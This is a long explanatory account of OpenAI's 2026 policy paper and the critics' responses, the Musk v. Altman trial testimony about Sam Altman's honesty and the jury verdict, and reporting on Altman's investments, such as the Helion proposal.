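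OpenAI did not write the paper in a hurry. Adrien Ecoffet, one of its researchers, said he had led a group of colleagues who suggested many of the proposals and commented on all of them. That would usually take at least weeks. The newsletter announcing the paper also advertised a grant programme and a workshop due to open in Washington in May. That afternoon Altman, Ecoffet and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, discussed the ideas at an online event, OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). Altman had also given Axios a long interview about them. The paper was online by 14:18, when Jacobine (2026), in *[OpenAI] Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, linked to it on a forum. That was 10:18 a.m. in New York if the forum uses universal time.

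These preparations show that OpenAI planned the paper before the article was published, but they don't show when it chose the release date. OpenAI had been answering the reporters' questions for months and knew an article was coming. No public evidence shows whether it knew the article's publication date when it scheduled its own release, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

If OpenAI did mean the paper to distract people from The New Yorker's investigation, it did not succeed, because the two came out on the same day and people who read about the paper also learned about the investigation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) said the paper followed reports of insiders' concerns about Altman, including talk of replacing him with Fidji Simo. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, also mentioned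 the investigation and wrote that many readers were asking how far to trust OpenAI's words and motives.

OpenAI also announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship that day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), it posted the news on social media at 12:12 p.m., a few hours after the article appeared. Farrow, who had just reported on OpenAI's dissolved safety teams, pointed out the timing.

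The fellowship pays outside researchers to study the safety and alignment of advanced AI from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) offers them a monthly stipend, computing power, mentors and a workspace at Constellation in Berkeley. Fellows also receive credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. They must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

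Farrow's suspicion is understandable, but OpenAI must have arranged the fellowship's dates, partner and application form in advance. As with the paper, the only question is whether it timed the announcement to coincide with the article. The fellowship is useful because it pays people to look for problems in AI systems. It can't replace an internal safety team, since researchers without internal access can't examine an unreleased model or object at a meeting about its launch, and OpenAI did not present it as a replacement. But The Next Web also noted that the company had disbanded another internal group, the Mission Alignment team, in February, after 16 months.

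### The argument over the ideas

People who had worked on AI policy recognised most of the proposals. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman that nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024 had covered the same ground and that she still had the notes. She did not think the ideas were wrong, but thought the difficulty was building something to carry them out. Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, agreed with OpenAI that governments are behind. She wanted governments to take the paper seriously as a way to set the agenda, but warned that OpenAI is "the most interested party" and should not also end the conversation.

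Zvi Mowshowitz went through the list on thezvi and rejected more of it than he accepted. His main economic principle is that a government that wants to redistribute money should tax some people and pay others directly. He therefore disliked the efficiency dividends and any requirement to give workers a say over how companies deploy AI. He thought these would help workers inefficiently and could paralyse companies. He would let people take their benefits from job to job but would not force employers to arrange it. He read the right to AI, the help for new AI businesses and the grid expansion as requests for money. He agreed that the grid has to grow but wanted the government to concentrate on removing regulatory barriers.

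Mowshowitz's criticism of the taxes is more technical. The United States taxes human labour heavily but has no equivalent tax on AI that does the same work, which gives companies an artificial reason to replace people. A higher tax on profits doesn't remove this incentive, because companies pay it whether people or machines did the work. Mowshowitz would cut income taxes on wages, and he asked why OpenAI had not considered taxing consumption. He also thinks general taxes on capital gains and corporate income slow growth, though he prefers them to taxes on wealth. This is a good argument about efficiency but less of an answer to OpenAI's concern about revenue, since cutting wage taxes would widen the revenue gap unless another tax made up for it.

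Mowshowitz dismissed the wealth fund, arguing that a government with massive debts should not set up an investment fund and can always tax the companies instead. He added that if the government ever lost the power to tax them, it would also lose the power to use the fund. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to excuse the Trump administration's policy of taking shares in companies such as Intel. His point about debt is strongest if the government borrows to buy shares, and weaker if AI companies donate them, since citizens would then gain assets without new borrowing. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, so it is hard to tell which kind of fund he was arguing against.

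Critics on the right and left made related objections. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, said that plans like OpenAI's entangle business with government and welcome vast new state powers. Futurism complained that the fund would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts when the government could instead expand unemployment insurance or a basic income. Diversifying the fund would reduce that risk but not remove it, since a crash in AI shares could pull down the rest of the market. Entangling business with government also creates a conflict of interest, since a government that owns part of the AI industry loses money when it regulates that industry strictly.

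Mowshowitz fully endorsed one economic idea, safety nets that respond to measured disruption, but he asked why OpenAI expected to end the extra support later, since more people will need help if AI keeps improving. He saw some room for displaced workers in healthcare, mainly where training and licensing limit the number of doctors and nurses, but doubted that care and education could absorb many. He also supported faster scientific research and noted that the president's budget would sharply cut research funding.

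On safety, he approved of audits, incident reports, tools for verifying AI output and international cooperation, but he thought nothing in the paper followed from the fact that superintelligent AI would be smarter than the people trying to manage it. In his view, a government could have written much the same document about the car or the internet. He agreed that government use of AI needs limits, but pointed out that OpenAI seemed content to supply the models without them. He answered the advice about corporate governance with "How's it working out for you?" He saw little use in new ways for the public to be heard, because he thought people already had plenty and politicians ignored them.

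He took the containment playbooks more seriously than most of the safety ideas but doubted that OpenAI understood how hard containment would be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, shared that doubt. He was glad that OpenAI had mentioned "loss of alignment or control", which he read as partly a polite way of saying that a superintelligence might kill everyone. If so, he argued, promising to try to contain it is far too little, and research grants for wealth funds and four-day weeks do not meet the company's duty to the people it puts at risk. He suggested that OpenAI say outright that the technology is horribly dangerous and that the company would prefer the whole world to move more slowly.

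The disagreement depends on what kind of failure people expect. If a dangerous model causes damage that people can detect and limit, as with a computer virus, a prepared response could save many lives, and public health and cybersecurity offer useful examples. If the model can anticipate the response, as Soares fears, the plan has to work before release, because a response afterwards may come too late. OpenAI can reasonably prepare for the milder case, but it mentions loss of control as one of its reasons for the paper, so readers could expect at least one proposal for preventing it that would slow the company down.

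The paper also had supporters. Writing the same day, Vincent welcomed the audits, the fund and the tools for tracing the origin of AI output, and argued that such tools could also trace the data that goes into AI, which would give the people who produce that data more bargaining power. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was wary of OpenAI's self-interest but called the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything public bodies had produced.

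### Promises and political spending

A larger group of critics could accept the ideas but did not believe OpenAI would fight for them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought something like this paper was the best direction for people who want AI to advance quickly. But he thought the proposals would require huge political effort and would not "emerge as an organic alternative" to regulation. Unless OpenAI made that effort, he saw the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", a way to oppose everyone else's rules while appearing to have better ones. He wanted the industry to redirect its lobbying and political money to the new agenda.

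Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's vaguer earlier documents and praised its ideas on audits, incident reports and government use. Elsewhere he said it was, for now, a cynical communications document and challenged OpenAI to prove him wrong through "costly actions". Daniel Eth, another commentator, asked people to imagine being a politician who hears OpenAI's leaders support regulation while they spend tens of millions of dollars through a super PAC to block it. Such a politician would probably pay more attention to the spending.

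Ecoffet replied that scepticism was "totally reasonable". He wrote that this was his first policy project and that he knew these were only words, but that OpenAI had to start somewhere and would have to do much more. His answer suggests that some of the people behind the paper believe in it, which makes it harder to dismiss as pure publicity. But he does not control OpenAI's lobbying, and Goldman reported that Chris Lehane's global affairs team wrote the final text. Many people also see Lehane as a force behind the super PAC.

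The company's record before April mostly supports the critics. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI, which the governor then vetoed. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the bill's provisions for audits and incident reports were similar to those in the paper. A company can oppose a bill and still favour parts of it, so OpenAI's opposition alone does not prove bad faith. But OpenAI passed up a chance to support audits when a legislature was about to require them.

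OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, a later California law that requires AI companies to be more open about safety, caused more resentment. According to Platformer, OpenAI sent a sheriff to the home of a nonprofit advocate for the bill to deliver a subpoena, a legal demand for information. It wanted to know whether Elon Musk influenced or directed the nonprofits that criticised it. Calvin said the company used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics, including Encode, and to weaken the bill. A company in a lawsuit may ask who is paying for campaigns against it, but subpoenas are expensive and frightening for a small organisation, and OpenAI sent these while legislators were still debating a bill the organisation supported.

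OpenAI also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. Altman once threatened to withdraw from Europe over the law, then quickly took it back. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability when its models contributed to serious harm, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. The bill would give OpenAI a reason to publish the reports, but people hurt by ordinary carelessness could lose their claim to compensation. OpenAI's support for the bill fits badly with its proposal that AI companies accept more accountability.

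The strongest example is Leading the Future, the super PAC that Eth had in mind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was its biggest donor. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had written the RAISE Act, the state's law on AI safety and transparency. OpenAI and the super PAC are legally separate, and Brockman can spend his money as he likes, so OpenAI is not formally responsible for the super PAC's campaigns. But voters and legislators will find it hard to separate OpenAI from its president's political donations and its policy chief's reported role. Calvin hoped that the paper would end attacks on politicians who promote "the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

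The paper's tone, at least, was new. In its January 2025 economic blueprint for the United States, OpenAI (2025) compared AI to the early car industry, which it said had been stunted in Britain. Fifteen months later, OpenAI asked for higher taxes on capital.

### What OpenAI has backed since

OpenAI has done more for the proposal's safety half than for its economic half. In June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal safety law based on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315. It later listed the same three measures in its public policy agenda and praised their rules on safety reports and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI was now supporting the RAISE Act, whose author Leading the Future had tried to keep out of Congress.

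OpenAI had less to lose by supporting rules that California and New York had already passed. The Institute for Security and Technology called the blueprint's approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt the states' rules nationally and then prevent states from setting their own. OpenAI argues that one standard would avoid a confusing set of different laws. This is a fair argument if the federal rules are strong and Congress keeps them up to date. California and New York acted when there was no federal law, but if Congress weakened the federal rules, states could no longer pass stricter ones.

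In the blueprint, OpenAI also answers a question about audits that the April paper left open. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. According to a CSO Online report carried by longform.social, regulators would not be able to approve or block a model under OpenAI's proposal, so a company could still release one that the government had found dangerous. That is weaker than the word "audit" suggests, though a published finding of serious danger would be hard for a company to ignore.

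OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supported Appia, an effort to turn international standards into tests that outside assessors can apply. Appia resembles the network of auditors in the April paper. In another statement, OpenAI admitted that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules" on the most serious risks and called for independent verification. Both steps are useful, but they require little sacrifice from OpenAI until someone uses the tests to report findings it does not welcome.

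OpenAI has spent little directly on the economic ideas. It promised research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was still deciding whom to fund, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Brockman's $50 million gift to the super PAC was 500 times the largest grant. The OpenAI Foundation, which has far more money, said in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that it would pay for work on the economic transition and on helping governments run their programmes well. OpenAI does not appear to have lobbied for higher taxes on capital gains or for a shorter working week, the two ideas that got most of the headlines in April.

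Altman has gone further on the wealth fund. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* quotes *Financial Times* reporting on a suggestion that OpenAI give a 5% stake in itself to a fund paying dividends to the government and citizens, and that other leading AI companies do the same. At OpenAI's April valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 in shares for each person in the United States. If the fund paid out 4% of that value a year, each person would get about $5 a year from OpenAI's part of it.

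According to the blog post, the stake would be too small to cover the damage if AI is as disruptive as its makers expect. The post also describes the proposal as an effort to curry favour with the Trump administration, whereas The New Republic viewed the April paper as an appeal to Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger public share. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Fortune (2026) described as a plan to give Americans half of the biggest AI companies. Altman's version would cost OpenAI's owners a tenth as much, but the companies would pay, which answers the question the April paper avoided. So far it is only a suggestion and does not commit OpenAI to anything.

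Mowshowitz had said in April that to convince him, OpenAI would have to spend large amounts of money and political influence on its proposals, even at the risk of antagonising opponents of AI regulation such as the investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI. The blueprint partly meets that condition by asking Congress for binding rules. A gift of $43 billion in shares would meet much more of it.

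## Altman's honesty as an issue in the Musk v. Altman trial

Three weeks after The New Yorker published the article, a federal court in Oakland, California, began hearing a lawsuit that Elon Musk had filed against Altman and OpenAI two years earlier. Several people who had worked with Altman described his conduct under oath, and lawyers for both sides could question them.

### What Musk sued over

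Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024. He accused OpenAI of violating a "Founding Agreement", and OpenAI called the case "frivolous" (Fortune, 2024). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* dates the federal case to 5 August 2024. Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI in its early years. He claimed that Altman, Greg Brockman and the company had breached a charitable trust, by using money given for a charitable purpose for something else, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026), Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

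Musk could have won on these claims without proving that Altman is dishonest in general. Altman's honesty mattered mainly because he was a witness. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that if they thought a witness had said one untrue thing, they could disregard all of the witness's testimony or only the untrue part. Musk's lawyers therefore had good reason to attack Altman's character, particularly since few prospective jurors had heard of him.

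Musk was also trying to influence people outside the courtroom. WIRED's *Elon Musk Boosts New Yorker's Sam Altman Exposé on X* confirmed that as the trial opened, he was using X, the social network he owns, to promote Farrow's post about the article. Days earlier, he had texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon "be the most hated men in America".

### What former colleagues said under oath

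Ilya Sutskever confirmed in testimony on Monday 11 May that in 2023 he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Farrow and Marantz had quoted from Sutskever's memos in The New Yorker, but the public could not check them. His sworn testimony that he wrote such a memo supports a central part of their article, though it does not establish that every incident he listed took place.

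Sutskever also said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal and had spent months gathering evidence, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). WilmerHale's review had found that the directors acted hastily. One director's long preparation does not refute that finding, but it makes it less likely that Sutskever acted on impulse.

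Sutskever's later change of sides had given Altman's supporters a reason to doubt him. He said in court that he signed the letter asking for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. He had publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, but the reason he gave was OpenAI's survival, so he was not retracting what he had written about Altman's honesty.

Helen Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. The directors had described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Farrow and Marantz had likewise found no single conclusive piece of evidence. Toner also said Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths". Jan Leike had made a similar complaint when he asked Altman not to suggest that the safety teams had approved the chip venture.

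Part of Toner's testimony slightly weakens the article's case, which depends on independent witnesses to a pattern of dishonesty. She said that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point for removing Altman, so at least some of the directors were sharing what they knew with each other. But they also had experiences of their own. Tasha McCauley, for example, had learned from an employee about the missed safety review in India.

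McCauley testified, also by video, that Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. She accused him of presiding over "a toxic culture of lying". That phrase was the most damaging of the trial for Altman, but it was a general judgment that jurors could not check as they could a specific statement.

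Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in her video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the usual safety procedures, when they had not, according to Dupré in *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. This charge is more serious than his silence about the India review, and it is easier to test because the lawyers know what they approved. Murati could have misunderstood Altman, or Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers, but somebody at OpenAI should be able to say which.

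Murati also confirmed that Altman had "pitted" executives against each other, one of the accusations in Sutskever's memo. Her testimony strengthens that accusation unless one of them learned of it from the other. Murati now runs Thinking Machines, a rival AI laboratory, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, so all three had reasons to dislike him. But unlike the article's anonymous sources, they risked prosecution if they lied.

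The exhibits also supported Farrow's claim that Altman helped to install Bret Taylor and Larry Summers on the new board. Musk's lawyers showed texts from the weekend after Altman's dismissal in which Altman, Taylor and Satya Nadella of Microsoft discussed a new board that would include Taylor and please all three of them, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Altman answered that he had needed reassurance before he would come back, and that the old board had made the appointments. Farrow's claim and Altman's answer can both be true, since the old directors were negotiating with Altman while his departure threatened to drive out the company's staff.

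The trial tested much less of Farrow and Marantz's reporting on safety. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, and would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. She said the case was about a charitable trust, and that a court might one day hold a trial on whether AI damages humanity, but "that is not this trial".

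### The cross-examination of 12 May

Altman testified on Tuesday 12 May, first answering friendly questions from OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, then began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said, "I believe so." When Molo asked whether he didn't know, Altman changed his answer to yes. Asked whether the jury should believe him, he said he would not tell the jurors what to think.

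Molo next asked Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman said he believed he was a truthful person and, when pressed, that there had surely been some time in his life when he had not been. He denied telling lies to advance his business interests. When Molo asked whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo pointed out that he had not asked what Altman believed about himself. Altman then said, "I do not think so", and added that he could not answer for the other people.

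Altman's hedged answers are weak evidence of dishonesty. Lawyers commonly advise witnesses not to claim more certainty than they have, and "I do not think so" is a reasonable reply to a question about everyone he has ever done business with. The answers still made a poor impression, because he hesitated over a question that most people would expect a chief executive to answer quickly.

Molo then listed the people who had questioned Altman's honesty, including the four former colleagues who had testified and the Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, counted seven former OpenAI officials whom Molo cited. Altman conceded that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar. He said he did not know what the four witnesses had said in court but disagreed with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).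 He may well not have heard McCauley's video, but the complaints cannot have surprised him, since Toner had made hers publicly in 2024.

Altman refused to accept that the board had fired him for lying. *Are you completely trustworthy?*, by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of "misunderstandings" and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". This was a clearer denial than his blog post of 10 April, where he wrote only that he had handled himself badly in a conflict with the directors. A misunderstanding could explain why a director misread one briefing, but misunderstandings do not as easily explain the repeated problems that the directors described over a long period.

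Molo also went back nearly 15 years to Loopt, Altman's first start-up, and alleged that Altman had lied about how many people used its app each day. He said that colleagues there had twice tried to remove Altman for "deceptive behavior". He also produced a message from the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI's future in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they had not trusted his judgments. They asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it affected his political goals. Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California. The message shows that two co-founders doubted his motives long before the 2023 dismissal, but not that he had lied to them, and both men went on working with him for years.

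Molo had one chance to catch Altman contradicting himself under oath. Altman had told the jury that morning that Musk tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, but in an earlier deposition he had said he was not sure. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the day live for The Verge, reported that Molo accused him of lying and that Altman asked to scroll up in the transcript for context. Molo refused, and a juror smiled. Comparing two sworn statements provides better evidence of dishonesty than listing people who dislike the witness, but Molo made the comparison less convincing by withholding the surrounding text. The statements may also differ because people remember more after their lawyers have shown them old emails.

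### The answer to the Senate about equity

Molo's most concrete example of a misleading statement was from Altman's testimony at a Senate hearing in May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Three years later, according to AIChief, Molo asked Altman to agree that he had not told the Senate about his interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund. Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator.

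Tech Brew wrote that "it now appears" Altman did have a stake when he testified to the Senate, but Gary Marcus had already made the same complaint in December 2023. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* described the Y Combinator holding as publicly known and said OpenAI acknowledged it on its own website. It also reported that Altman had held a stake through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia. That stake had not been public, and Altman said he had since given it up. If he still had it in May 2023, his answer to Kennedy left out two interests, one of which the senators had no way to find out about.

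Whether the answer was false depends on the meaning of "equity". Altman held no shares directly, and someone who owns part of a fund does not usually say that he has equity in each company the fund has bought. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. But Kennedy was plainly asking whether Altman stood to profit, and Altman used the lack of equity to suggest that he worked for almost nothing, when he could have disclosed his indirect stake in one more sentence. The episode therefore fits the complaint that he leaves people with a convenient impression, but it is weak evidence that he tells outright lies.

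### Why the judge stopped the question about the article

After several minutes of accusations, Molo turned to the article and told Altman that it "basically calls you dishonest". OpenAI's lawyers objected. Gonzalez Rogers wanted Molo to move on from the people who had called Altman a liar, because he had already spent more than ten minutes on them. According to The Ringer, she told him he had made his point. Reports from that day do not mention a formal legal ground for her decision, but her impatience suggests that repetition was at least part of the reason.

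American courts have several reasons to exclude a magazine investigation from evidence. The best known is the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a lawyer from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true. Such an article contains two layers of hearsay, because neither the reporters nor the people they quote are testifying. OpenAI's lawyers could not have asked an anonymous board member how he knew that Altman was "unconstrained by truth". Jurors might also have trusted a famous reporter's conclusion instead of forming their own.

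Federal rules also limit attacks on a witness's character. A lawyer may ask a witness about specific acts that bear on his truthfulness, but if the witness denies them, the lawyer generally cannot introduce outside documents just to prove the denial wrong. A judge can also exclude relevant evidence that would waste time or only repeat what jurors have already heard. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether the article was accurate, and none of these rules required her to. Musk lost little from her intervention because Sutskever had confirmed his memo in person the day before, which was better evidence than a magazine's quotations from it.

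Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. Savitt told reporters that the questioning had been "character assassination" and likened Molo to a rabid dog. Their complaint was fair about Loopt and the Amodeis, whose accusations Molo put to Altman. A lawyer's questions are not evidence, but jurors can find them hard to forget. The complaint was much less fair about Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, whose sworn testimony the jury had already heard.

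### The attack on Musk's own credibility

OpenAI's lawyers had also challenged Musk's credibility. The Mendocino Voice reported that Savitt suggested Musk's trial testimony about what he had read in a 2018 term sheet differed from his earlier sworn testimony. The term sheet outlined how investors could put money into OpenAI's planned for-profit arm. Altman testified that he had gone through the plans with Musk and then emailed him the term sheet. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, published by *Ars Technica*, listed further embarrassments, including that Musk said he never loses his temper and then raised his voice at OpenAI's lawyer.

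OpenAI also cited private messages to argue that Musk had tried to recruit its staff while still on its board. It said that after he left, he kept track of its decisions through Shivon Zilis, a director who is the mother of four of his children. In February 2025, six months after Musk filed the federal case, a group led by his AI company offered to buy OpenAI for $97 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that OpenAI must remain a charity.

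These attacks mattered more directly to the legal case than Molo's did. The defendants said Musk had sued too late, so the jury had to decide when he learned what OpenAI was doing. If he had read the term sheet in 2018, or if Zilis had kept him informed, he could hardly claim to have found out years later. No question in the case depended as directly on whether Altman had misled his directors.

Neither Musk nor Altman seemed especially reliable by the end of the trial. Paul Graham, who had disputed the article's account of Altman's departure from Y Combinator, wrote on X as the trial began that he did not think Altman was "less honest than Elon". This was faint praise, and it gave no reason to believe either man. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

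Molo still built part of his closing argument on Altman's honesty. He asked jurors whether they would walk across a high, frightening bridge over a gorge if a woman assured them that it rested on "Sam Altman's version of the truth". People in the courtroom chuckled, but the analogy did not address the weaknesses that WIRED had noticed in Musk's legal case. Altman and Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, had both testified that they did not recall Musk attaching special conditions to his donations. Without such conditions, there might have been no charitable trust to breach.

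### The verdict and the planned appeal

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May and reached a verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). All nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

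The legal ground for the verdict was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a lawsuit. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so a three-year limit excluded claims over anything he had known about before 5 August 2021. devtake reported a later cut-off, 5 August 2022, for one of the claims. Musk said he did not realise that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity until he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in late 2022. That would have put his claims within either deadline, but the jurors rejected his account and found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

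The verdict does not settle whether Altman is honest, because the verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether he told the truth on the stand, whether he had misled his board, Musk or the Senate, or whether he and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. If the verdict reflects on anyone's credibility, it is Musk's, because the jury rejected his account of when he knew. Jurors may still have thought he was sincere, since people can misremember when a suspicion began.

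Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but jurors never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct should count against him. Musk said that nobody following the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". He was right that the jury had not ruled on the merits, but time limits protect defendants from having to answer claims after memories have faded and documents have disappeared, and much of this case concerned conversations from 2015 to 2018.

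Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the case by early December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and mainly review legal errors. If Musk won the appeal, there would probably be further proceedings about his donations. Whether he had attached conditions to them would still matter more than Altman's general reputation for honesty.

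## The inquiries into Altman's outside investments

On 16 April 2026, ten days after The New Yorker's article, Berber Jin and Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal reported on Altman's personal investments and on the business OpenAI did, or nearly did, with companies he partly owns. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, relied heavily on their work when he wrote to Altman on 8 May. Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine the same conflicts of interest before OpenAI's IPO.

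Directors were already uneasy in 2023, before either article appeared, about how little they knew of Altman's start-up holdings, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarised the Journal's findings. Some who voted to dismiss him thought they could not judge what he stood to gain from deals he was making for OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit also accused him of steering OpenAI towards companies he had a stake in.

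### What Altman owns

Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, a portfolio as large as that of a big venture capital firm. Quartz reported that an earlier Journal investigation had valued it at $2.8 billion or more. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024, and he holds no shares in it directly. He has pledged some of his start-up shares to JPMorgan as collateral for a line of credit, which he uses to make further investments. A higher valuation for those start-ups can help him before he sells any shares, because banks generally lend more against more valuable collateral.

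Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. At the end of 2025 these were worth more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Most of that was his stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion power company. He also held stakes worth $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

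Even a large OpenAI deal can pose only a small financial conflict for Altman. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing contract with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million. If the contract had doubled Cerebras's value, he would have gained another $3.2 million, or about 0.08% of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion.

The Journal described two more cases. In summer 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office had invested, about a possible deal with OpenAI that included data centres in space. Business Standard reported that under one proposal OpenAI would make a series of investments, which might cost billions, and end up with a controlling stake. The talks are no longer active. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped to establish.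 He sits on its board but owns no shares, so he would not profit directly from a higher valuation. He still has duties to both companies when they negotiate.

### The Helion proposal

Helion is trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant. Fusion is still unproven as a commercial source of electricity, and Helion has no revenue. Altman became chairman of its board in 2015 and left the board in March 2026. In 2021 he invested $375 million of his own money, three-quarters of a $500 million funding round, according to GeekWire. He testified in May that he owned roughly a third of the company.

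Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion when the company was running low on cash and behind on its promises of a technical breakthrough. The investment would have been half of a planned $1 billion round at a valuation of about $35 billion, about six and a half times the $5.4 billion at which private investors had previously valued Helion.

Altman stood to gain from a high price for Helion's shares, even though OpenAI, where he was chief executive, had an interest in a low one. A private company's valuation is the price per share that the latest investors pay, multiplied by the total number of shares, so a higher price also raises the value of earlier investors' stakes. At a valuation of $35 billion, Altman's stake would have been worth about $10 billion, a gain on paper of more than $8 billion without investing another dollar. OpenAI's $500 million would have bought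 about 1.4% of Helion, compared with roughly 8% at the old valuation.

Shares in OpenAI would have given Altman more reason to care about its value, but they would not have removed this conflict, because his stake in the company on the other side of the deal was too large. If he had owned 5% of OpenAI and OpenAI had lost the whole $500 million, his share of the loss would have been $25 million, a tiny fraction of his possible gain on Helion.

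The proposal has a more innocent explanation. OpenAI needs a great deal of electricity, and Altman had risked $375 million on Helion before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that he believes in its technology. But believing in a company he partly owns also makes him a poor judge of what OpenAI should pay for it. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some avoided the internal channel set up to discuss the proposal because they feared their messages might become evidence in court.

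OpenAI decided not to invest in Helion, but it signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from the company by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion cited the agreement in talks with prospective investors. Such an option may cost OpenAI little if Helion never builds the plants, but it can still raise the value of Altman's shares because investors may see it as a sign of future demand. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion.

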